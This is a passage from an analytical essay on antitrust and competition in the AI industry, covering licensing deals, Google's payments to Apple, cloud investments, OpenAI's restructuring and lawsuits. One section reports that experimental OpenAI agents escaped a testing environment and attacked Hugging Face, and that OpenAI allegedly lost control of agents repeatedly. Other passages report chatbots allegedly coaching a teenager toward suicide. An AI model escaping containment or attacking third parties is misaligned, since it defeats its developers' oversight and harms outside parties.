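### Training on licensed or open data

A developer can avoid much of this risk by training on material whose use nobody disputes. In June 2025 a group led by EleutherAI, a non-profit research organisation, released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it. They performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which were trained on far more contested material with a similar amount of computing.

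That is good evidence that small models do not need unlicensed books, but weaker evidence that large ones don't. Neither model was trained on more than two trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), while Meta used more than 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024. Lemley and Noti-Victor doubt that training only on old or public-domain works would be effective, and cite criticism that an earlier open collection, Common Corpus, does not work well in every field.

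Some licensed material is cheap. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) reports prices from deals between 2020 and 2025 of €0.30 to €2 for an independent music track and $1 to $4 for a minute of video. At those rates, 100,000 tracks would cost €30,000 to €200,000, and 10,000 hours of video would cost $600,000 to $2.4 million. A startup with a $15 million round could afford either. But independent tracks do not replace the major labels' catalogues, which their owners can refuse to license.

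Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also argue that free public datasets hold down the price of commercial data. Two of their examples are Common Crawl, a collection of copied web pages, and LAION, a collection of links to images. Much of this material is copyrighted. Both datasets are free to download, but if courts required a licence for training, a startup would need permission to use most of the material and would lose a free alternative to commercial data.

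Jing thinks exclusive licences are the more serious danger because they would keep competitors out whatever courts decide about fair use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most licences are not exclusive, but they treat News Corp's agreement with OpenAI as an exception and say that exclusivity raised its price. The contract is secret, so outsiders cannot check what it forbids.

### The cost of computing

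Any firm that wants to match the largest developers must spend more on computing than on data. OpenAI's News Corp licence costs about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, mostly for computing. A startup would need to raise billions to build a competing frontier model even if every court ruled that training requires no licence, and a startup that can raise that much can also pay for news.

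Licences matter more to developers that spend less on computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. Still, a licence on News Corp's terms would cost about nine times that amount every year. As computing gets cheaper for a given level of performance, a flat licence fee becomes a larger part of what an entrant has to raise.

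Ross already had the court opinions and needed little computing power by today's standards, but it lacked good training examples, which its main competitor owned. In specialised markets like this, requiring licences can determine who enters, because the owner may refuse to grant one at any price.

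## Payments to companies that might have competed

Unlike the newspapers and novelists that AI developers have paid, Apple could have competed with the company paying it, Google, by building a search engine. Google pays Apple many times more each year than AI developers are known to have paid for content. Courts have examined Google's payments to Apple in more detail than any other deal of this kind, and the result now affects AI assistants as well.

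### Google's payments to Apple

Google has been the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser since 2003, so searches typed into the address bar go to Google unless users change a setting. In return, Apple gets 36 percent of the net advertising revenue from those searches. Trial slides from the US Department of Justice show that the contract ran until 2026, with options to renew until 2031.

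The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024), he put Google's payment to Apple for 2022 at about $20 billion, nearly double the 2020 amount.

Mehta found that this money gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. Apple had considered building one and estimated that running it would cost $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search. Google estimated that Apple would also need about $20 billion to reproduce Google's search infrastructure. In 2018 Apple calculated that even if it kept 80 percent of the searches, it would lose more than $12 billion in revenue in the first five years after leaving Google.

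The contract gave Apple a strong disincentive to build its own search engine. If Google's $20 billion payment was 36 percent of its revenue from Apple's users, that revenue was about $56 billion. An Apple search engine would have had to earn $26 billion, nearly half as much, to replace the payment and cover $6 billion in running costs. Without the payment, it would have had to earn only the $6 billion. These estimates come from different years, and Microsoft would probably have paid Apple something to use its search engine, Bing, so the real difference was smaller.

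While its contract with Google lasted, Apple could not make its own search engine the default in Safari, but it never promised to stay out of search, the way a generic drug maker paid to delay its product promises to stay off the market. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive responsible for the deal, testified in 2025 that he couldn't say he disagreed that the payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine. In a court declaration a few months earlier, he gave other reasons, including the cost, the risk that AI would soon change search, and Apple's reluctance to build an advertising business that tracks users. Apple had billions of dollars a year at stake when he wrote that, but the reasons are plausible. Apple could afford to build a search engine, but it might not have done so even without the payments.

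Google's payments also bought a valuable default position. In one experiment, researchers paid people to use Bing on their desktop computers for 14 days, and a third of those who accepted chose to keep it afterwards. Many said it was better than they had expected. Most people never try another search engine this way, so being the default brings in a lot of searches, and Google would have paid for it even if Apple had no chance of becoming a competitor.

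### What the judge allowed

By the time Mehta held hearings on the remedy in 2025, chatbots had become the most likely threat to Google. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), he barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google cannot pay partners to distribute one of these products on the condition that they also distribute another, or that they keep any of them in place for more than a year. It also cannot stop partners from offering rival search engines or AI products. The order, which lasts six years, also requires Google to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results.

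Mehta let Google keep paying for default positions, although he accepted that a ban might open the market and encourage Apple to enter it. He expected Apple to keep Google as the default even without payment, because its customers prefer Google, and a ban would then save Google tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, feared that losing Google's money could put it out of business. Mehta also hoped that AI developers, who were raising huge sums, could bid against Google for these positions. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

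His prediction for the first day of a ban is convincing, but a company deciding whether to build a search engine looks years ahead, and Apple can expect to be paid as long as it doesn't replace Google. According to Quartz, a Morgan Stanley analyst responded to the ruling by dropping the idea that Apple needed its own search engine, since Apple could charge others for access to its users. The one-year limit helps companies that already have a product to sell to Apple, such as OpenAI, more than it encourages Apple to build its own.

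Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google says Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it gave their users the best experience and would earn them the most, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Google also wants to avoid sharing its search data with AI developers such as OpenAI. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports Google's argument that these developers' products did not exist in the period the lawsuit covered and are succeeding without its help.

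The government argues that Mehta made a legal error by rejecting the payment ban without deciding whether it was needed, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). The states say Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear them as early as 9 December 2026.

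### Gemini on other companies' phones

Google has also begun paying for placement of its AI assistant. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company had been paying Samsung every month since January to install the Gemini app on Samsung phones. Gemini had just replaced Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, on the side button of Samsung's newest phones. Under Mehta's order, Google can keep paying as long as Samsung is free to offer other assistants.

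In AI, the money goes the other way, from Apple to Google. In January 2026 the companies announced that Apple would base its next models on Gemini, including those behind a new version of its assistant, Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Apple was already training its own models, so it was more likely to become a competitor in AI than in search. But it had postponed the new Siri in 2025 because the work was going badly, and it could finish sooner with Gemini. According to iClarified (2026), by May 2026 Apple was also preparing to let other companies' assistants into its iPhone software. That would be an odd move if it had agreed to protect Gemini from competition.

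Apple and Google now have two large contracts with each other, and a favourable price in one could pay for a concession in the other. If Google would normally charge $3 billion a year for what Apple gets for $1 billion, Apple gets a benefit worth $2 billion a year, perhaps for giving up on a model of its own. Nothing public suggests this happened, but the terms are secret and, unlike drug makers, the two companies do not have to report related contracts to the FTC.

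### Cloud companies and the developers they fund

Most AI developers can't afford to build the data centres they need, so they rent computing power from cloud companies. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also make AI models. FTC staff studied three of their partnerships with AI developers, using the agency's power to demand documents. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion.

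The investors received large shareholdings and certain rights to a share of the developers' revenue. Depending on the contract, they could also get consultation rights, some control over the developer or some exclusive rights. The developers got discounted computing, but had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud service. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and gets $700 million of it back in cloud orders that cost $400 million to fill. It has paid a net $700 million for shares valued at $1 billion.

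FTC staff warned that a cloud company that invests in an AI developer might limit the computing power it sells to the developer's competitors, and might use what it learns about the developer's technology and customers to build competing products. They also warned that the developer might find it hard to change suppliers. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and their confidential evidence stops at September 2024. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke said it was uncertain how significant the staff's report would be under the Trump administration. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who partly dissented from the report, became the agency's chairman three days after its release.

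These investments increased competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic were the entrants and could not have trained models that compete with Google's without the money. A promise by Microsoft more closely resembles a drug maker's payment to a rival to delay entry. According to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, the company's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own until 2030. Press accounts say the contract also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. Microsoft, which could easily afford to enter, had therefore agreed to hold back, and it received rights to OpenAI's technology.

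OpenAI had an innocent reason to want such a clause, since it was giving its research to a company that could copy it. The companies dropped the restriction in October 2025, and Microsoft soon announced a team to build advanced models. This suggests that the clause had been holding Microsoft back, although Microsoft might also have started the work because it trusted OpenAI less.

Part ownership can also weaken competition, even without a promise not to compete. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the October 2025 agreement. If Microsoft's chatbot takes a customer who would have brought OpenAI $100 in profit, Microsoft's share of the loss is about $27. Microsoft still gains from winning the customer, but less than a competitor with no stake in OpenAI would. Google's stake in Anthropic, about 14 percent according to court filings reported in March 2025, has a smaller effect.

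### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

Large companies can also take over much of a startup without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of Inflection, the chatbot company he had co-founded. It reportedly paid about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and another $30 million so that Inflection would not sue over the hiring. Inflection's investors got their money back, and what remained of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

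Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google made one with Character.AI that August for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI then stopped training its own large models, which its interim chief executive said had become too expensive. Other companies could in principle buy the same non-exclusive licences, but they could not hire the same people, who were often the most valuable part of the business.

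Most of these startups were already competing, but they might not have lasted much longer. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but its chatbot had few users. Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, had stronger prospects. In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, reportedly agreed to pay Groq about $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired its founder. Three months earlier, investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion. The higher price could mean that Nvidia saw more in the technology than investors did, or that it paid extra to weaken a competitor.

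US agencies reportedly looked into several of these deals but had published no conclusions by the end of 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission went further and also examined cloud investments.

| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Not a merger, because Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
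| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Not a new merger, because Microsoft's influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Outside its powers, because Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Not a merger, because Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, September 2024 | A merger, but no threat to competition |
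| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, September 2024 | A merger, but national authorities withdrew their requests for a review |

Only the CMA's Inflection decision assessed harm to competition. The CMA treated the hiring of a team as a merger, so that firms cannot avoid review by hiring a team instead of buying the company. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been unable to increase or keep its users. The other outcomes depended on the limits of merger law. The Commission could not review the Inflection deal after the EU's highest court ruled in an unrelated case that national authorities cannot refer mergers they have no power to review. A CMA official said the OpenAI decision should not be read as a finding that the deal raised no competition concerns.

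### The case for leaving these deals alone

The law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks regulators are trying to punish offences that nobody has committed. He describes the partnerships between cloud companies and startups as a sensible division of labour in which the cloud companies supply money and computing and the startups supply ideas. Most developers deal with several cloud companies, so no single investor can easily shut out the others. He adds that leading technology companies often lose their position quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. He does worry about one market failure, the unlicensed use of copyrighted work, and wants courts to enforce copyright more strictly. Lemley and Noti-Victor fear that stricter enforcement would protect the same incumbents.

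Events since the FTC staff finished their study support him on the cloud investments. Microsoft gave up its exclusive role as OpenAI's cloud supplier in January 2025, and in November OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. That same month Anthropic, already backed by Amazon and Google, accepted investments from Microsoft and Nvidia and promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. No court ordered these changes, but the companies knew that regulators were watching them, so the changes don't prove that scrutiny was unnecessary.

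His argument is weaker for Google and Apple, because Google has led search for more than two decades. Safari had been out for 17 years when the government sued, and the appeals are still undecided. Delay also does harm when a large company hires away a startup's team, because a regulator that objects later cannot easily put the startup back together. A duty to report such deals would be milder than blocking them. The Justice Department asked for such a duty to cover Google's AI investments, but Mehta refused because the investments had nothing to do with the contracts he had found illegal.

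## Deals with public authorities, unions, campaigners and injured families

Unlike Apple, which could have built a search engine, attorneys general, teachers' unions and grieving parents are unlikely to become competitors. A deal with them entrenches the firm if they give up their power to sue, refuse permission or criticise, and the public gets little in return.

Four questions help tell whether a deal has entrenched the firm instead of constraining it. Does the challenger's income now grow with the firm's sales, as the states' income did after the tobacco settlement? Did the challenger give up its power to sue or criticise? Do the terms burden the firm's rivals more than the firm itself? And did the firm change what it does?

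### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled, with a cap on investors' profits. In 2024 it proposed a for-profit company that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Investors wanted a change, and SoftBank could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan.

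Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit exists to help, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 both said they would not object to its restructuring. The restructuring still ended the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

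The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists OpenAI's concessions. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholder returns. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests. The company must publish a yearly report on its mission and meet Attorney General Rob Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must also give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a move out of California.

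Bonta can enforce these terms in a San Francisco court, and they last until both sides agree in writing to end them. Ordinary Californians cannot sue under the agreement, because they are not parties to it. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may give them up. Bonta would get notice of any change to those shares, but the agreement does not explicitly let him veto it.

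Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, so they are largely supervising themselves. The agreement required OpenAI to appoint one more director who served only the nonprofit, and in September 2026 it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the company.

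Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, has since given evidence that partly answers him. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and the company had not resisted. But the committee has had its powers since September 2024, and the agreement only preserved them, so the attorneys general may have had nothing to do with the delays.

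In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI realised its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack. The committee's role before the escape is unknown. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to oversee the company.

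Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Jennings had done so too. Later that month Bonta sued. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had promised his office "timely information" in the 2025 agreement, but that promise seems to have secured less than its wording suggested.

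Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which he could have used without the agreement. The agreement did not stop him from suing, because it stated that it would not affect any other case and that he waived none of his rights. It did not end other people's challenges either. A day after OpenAI announced the restructuring, Musk's lawyer promised to keep fighting it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

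The attorneys general have no share in OpenAI's sales, and Bonta's office can recover only the cost of certain reviews. But California gains jobs and tax revenue as OpenAI grows, and Bonta counted the company's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he won, so he has some reason not to be too strict. The nonprofit has a much bigger financial interest, because its stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026 and a long safety delay could reduce that. The nonprofit could remove this conflict by selling its ordinary shares, and according to Fortune (2026) it would still control the board through its special shares.

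No competitor has to accept these terms, so they cannot have raised an entrant's costs. They do constrain OpenAI compared with the plan it gave up, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight. But OpenAI also gained uncapped profits and an easier route to the stock market, neither of which it had under its previous structure, and Not For Private Gain calls the result a major loss for the public.

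### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents, sponsored a California bill in 2025 to restrict children's use of chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Common Sense then proposed a measure with similar rules for the November 2026 ballot. In December OpenAI proposed its own, which largely repeated a chatbot law that Newsom had signed in October.

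Each proposal provided that the one with more "yes" votes would win (CalMatters, 2026). OpenAI could therefore win without persuading anyone to reject the stricter rules, as long as its milder ones got slightly more "yes" votes.

On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI accepted more than existing law required, but the measure left out two parts of the original Common Sense proposal, a ban on students' smartphones in schools and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. The remaining provisions included age checks, parental controls, no advertising aimed at children, and independent safety audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). California's attorney general would have enforced the rules through investigations and fines.

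Other campaigners were angry that Common Sense had negotiated alone. Two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws wrote to legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from California's existing consumer protections. In the letter, published by Common Cause (2026), they also objected that the measure protected children only from "severe harms", a definition that left out emotional distress. Later changes would have needed a two-thirds vote of the legislature, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. A weak rule could have been worse for the campaigners than no rule, because it would have been so hard to strengthen.

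OpenAI gave up the ballot campaign within five weeks. On 12 February Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision and promised to oppose any bill that copied the measure. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that was still asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely, partly because it would have limited families' ability to sue.

The legislature then took over. On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. According to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026), the law requires chatbot companies to verify ages, offer parental controls and crisis support, and limit advertising to children. It also makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful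 output, including sexual material, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates a user from family and friends.

These harms go well beyond those the objectors thought the ballot measure covered. The critics who stayed outside the deal probably contributed to this broader coverage, since the deal would have fixed a narrower rule in place. But OpenAI also negotiated over the new law and praised the result.

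Common Sense did not promise to stop lobbying, and said in January that it would use the legislature or the ballot, whichever worked. It had collaborated with OpenAI on educational material since 2024, but there is no public sign that its income depends on OpenAI's sales. Its concession was to put its name on a weaker proposal, which made it harder for other campaigners to criticize it as weak.

### Do large firms want to be regulated?

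The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists wanted them for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they removed their legal competition. On this view, it is a warning sign when a campaign group and a large AI developer back the same rule, because the rule may protect children and also keep out firms that cannot afford to comply.

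The ballot measure's audits show how this could work. If an audit cost $500,000 a year, it would be a trivial expense for OpenAI but would take half the income of a startup with $1 million in revenue. Critics made the same complaint when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, although he also said that the rules should not burden small companies.

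The usual reply is that large firms mostly lobby against regulation, and would not spend so much doing so if they wanted rules as a barrier to entry. OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 and the children's bill in 2025. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged the state not to duplicate requirements that other governments had set. Its policy chief at the time favoured a federal freeze on state AI laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed them, according to Forlini.

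This record shows that OpenAI did not want those particular laws, but a firm can gain from a rule it fought. American technology companies lobbied hard against Europe's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors a week after the regulation took effect. Because the websites tended to keep the largest vendors, the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this effect had faded by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising.

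It is therefore more useful to look at whom a rule covers than at who supported it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked Newsom to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and very large training runs. If the new duties had the same threshold, they would not apply to startups, and OpenAI would have been asking for a rule that bound itself and its largest rivals.

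Adam's Law may be harder on small firms, because age checks and crisis support cost money however few users a chatbot has. The law also treats large firms unequally. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of it because it does not allow users under 18. A startup could presumably do the same, but losing teenage customers would hurt a homework helper more than a company that sells to businesses. Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the negotiations, where lobbyists for a startup with ten employees would have struggled to get the same attention.

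### A share of chip sales to China

The American government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China because they could help the Chinese military. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China in return for licences. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive had bargained him down.

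The payment faced obvious legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a port charge on exported cargo because it rose with the cargo's value. The export control statute also forbids fees for considering a licence application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay. The companies were also best placed to challenge the payment, but they had little reason to risk their licences by doing so.

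In December Trump offered to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share. In January 2026 the government replaced the share with a tariff. A new export rule required the chips, which come from Taiwan, to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and a proclamation imposed a 25 percent tariff on their entry. This avoided the most direct constitutional problem, since Congress can tax imports and has let the president impose tariffs on national security grounds. An opponent could still argue that a tariff on chips bound for China is in effect an export tax.

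None of the other deals ties the challenger's income so closely to the firm's sales. If Nvidia sells $1 billion of these chips, the government collects $250 million, more than its export control agency's 2024 budget of roughly $190 million. The money goes to the Treasury, not to the officials who decide on licences, but those officials work for an administration that has presented the income as an achievement. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned that the August arrangement would give the government an incentive to approve sales that strengthen Chinese AI.

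The government can still refuse a licence, and it may have had better reasons than revenue for approving the sales. Administration officials argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology instead of Huawei's. If they were right, the sales would have made sense without any payment, and the tariff merely takes some of Nvidia's profit for the public. But nobody can now tell whether an approval reflects the security argument or the revenue, so the money casts doubt on a decision that might have been sound, as a large payment to a generic drug maker does.

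The percentage is the same for every seller, so it does not penalise small chip designers. Another condition in the January rule might hurt them, because it limits a chip's sales to China to half its sales in the United States. A designer with few American customers could therefore sell very little in China. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from selling the H200 to China.

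### Unions and teachers

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced an academy to train teachers to use AI. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, and OpenAI promised $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical help. Anthropic added $500,000 for the first year. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers, so the companies would be paying about $57 per teacher.

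The grants are fixed, so the union does not earn more if schools buy more chatbots. They are also small, at less than $3 per member a year. But the companies may gain customers, because teachers tend to keep using the tools they learned on. In November 2025 OpenAI also made a version of ChatGPT free to American schoolteachers until June 2027. A startup with a better classroom product cannot easily match either offer.

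Grants can also make an organisation reluctant to criticise its donors. Evidence so far suggests that unions have kept speaking out. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has partnered with Microsoft since December 2023 but has continued to campaign for state AI laws and against federal attempts to block them. The teachers' union left the social network X in January 2026 because its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of children. Criticising X was easier than criticising Microsoft would have been, because X was not funding the academy.

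In an earlier deal with Microsoft, a union traded its support more openly. The Communications Workers of America had asked the Federal Trade Commission to look hard at Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard, a video game company. In June 2022 Microsoft promised to stay neutral if Activision's workers tried to form a union. The Communications Workers then urged the agency to approve the purchase, which left people who thought the merger would harm competition with one fewer ally.

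The workers did get what the union had bargained for. Microsoft has recognised unions at several of its game studios, and in December 2023 it agreed with one of those unions to limit how it uses AI at work. If the merger raised prices, players paid part of the cost of those gains. The teachers' academy poses less of this risk, because no public term requires the union to support anything, but it has not limited what the companies do.

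### Families

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product that could be defective, and declined to hold at that stage that the First Amendment protected a chatbot's words as speech.

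Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders do not know how much the families received, whether the companies promised to change anything, or whether the parents may still speak freely about what happened.

Conway's ruling is still public, and lawyers for other families can cite it. But it is a trial judge's opinion at an early stage, so it does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended any chance that an appeals court would uphold it. The next family will have to argue again that a chatbot is a product. A developer with a large legal budget can afford to contest that claim in case after case, while a small one may settle at once.

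The lawsuits still helped change the company. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators and legislators were also pressing it by then, but the families' complaints had made the conversations themselves public, which a private settlement in 2024 would not have done.

The settlement also did not protect the company from the states. Kentucky's attorney general sued it the same month. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general asked the court to protect children in the proceedings, in a filing that also raised serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices.

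OpenAI faces similar claims from more families. EPIC counted at least seven by March 2026, over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and Raine's parents are among those who have sued. Their complaint was public for a year before Newsom signed the law named after their son. If OpenAI had quietly settled with the parents in the first month, the parents might have been better off, but the legislators who wrote the law would have had much less information.

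## Applying the drug settlement test to AI deals

If OpenAI settles with Adam Raine's parents, it will almost certainly pay them, because defendants usually pay plaintiffs. In the drug settlements, brand-name drug makers sued generic makers and then paid them. Regulators could easily spot these reverse payments, but few AI deals include one.

### Which way the money goes

In the AndroGel case, Justice Breyer, writing for the Supreme Court, compared the drug payments with two ordinary settlements. A company that sues for $100 million may accept $40 million, or it may pay to settle the defendant's counterclaim. In both settlements, he wrote, the party receiving money has a claim for damages and gets no more than the claim is worth. Generic makers usually have no claim for damages against the company paying them.

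The book authors whom Anthropic paid had a claim against it, and publishers that license their work without suing are selling licenses. In both cases the developer pays a supplier, and it would do so whether it only wanted the material or also hoped to burden smaller competitors, so the direction of payment doesn't show which motive it had. Google's payments to Apple do go from an incumbent to a potential competitor, as in the drug cases. But neither company had sued the other, and companies often pay each other for distribution.

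A settlement can break antitrust law without any payment to a rival. Breyer relied on a 1963 case in which three companies with claims to sewing machine patents settled their differences. A fight between them might have exposed information that would invalidate some of the patents. They gave the broadest claims to the company best able to enforce them against everyone else, including Japanese manufacturers, and the Court held the arrangement illegal. An AI settlement would resemble that arrangement if a developer agreed to help a record label pursue other developers. No AI deal made public so far contains such a term.

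Exclusivity is a more useful sign of entrenchment than the direction of payment, because an exclusive licence takes something away from competitors however courts rule on fair use. A term that imposes costs on outsiders, as the tobacco settlement's escrow laws did, is nearly as useful a sign. Secrecy alone is a weak sign, since companies also keep ordinary contracts secret.

An unexplained price is harder to use as evidence against an AI deal. *The Actavis Inference*, by Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues, treats a drug settlement as suspect when it combines a large unexplained payment with delayed entry. The terms of a typical AI licence do not delay anyone's entry, and statutory copyright damages are so high that even a small chance of losing in court can explain a very large payment. A high price is stronger evidence when the developer has no past copying to pay for, because the value of the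 material is then the only innocent explanation.

### Five considerations, four deals

Breyer considered whether a deal can harm competition, whether it has a good justification, whether the paying company has market power, how large the payment is, and whether the parties could have settled some other way.

Google's payments to Apple could harm competition, since Judge Mehta found that they gave Apple a reason not to build a search engine. Universal's settlement with Udio also reduced competition in one respect, because Udio's customers can no longer put their songs on streaming services, where those songs competed with the work of Universal's artists. But Udio is not Universal's only licensee. In September, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a multi-year licence to ElevenLabs for a service on which fans will remix songs by participating artists. ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group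 Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026) lists Spotify, Nvidia and Klay as other licensees.

Amazon's licence from The New York Times could hurt competitors only indirectly, if a judge accepts it as proof of a market in training licences. The first companies to suffer would be OpenAI and Microsoft, which the Times is suing, and neither is a small entrant. The government takes the same percentage of chip sales from every seller, so its share has little effect on competition between chip makers. The danger is that officials will approve exports they would otherwise have refused, and antitrust law is not meant to prevent that.

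Amazon has the best justification of the four. It gets current articles and the right to show excerpts, which fair use might not give it. Universal's justification for the closed platform, like Warner's for limiting Suno's downloads, depends on whether the training infringed copyright, which is undecided. Google paid for a valuable default position, but Mehta did not accept that this justified an exclusive contract. Administration officials have given a security reason for letting Nvidia sell to China, which may explain the approvals but not why the government should charge for them.

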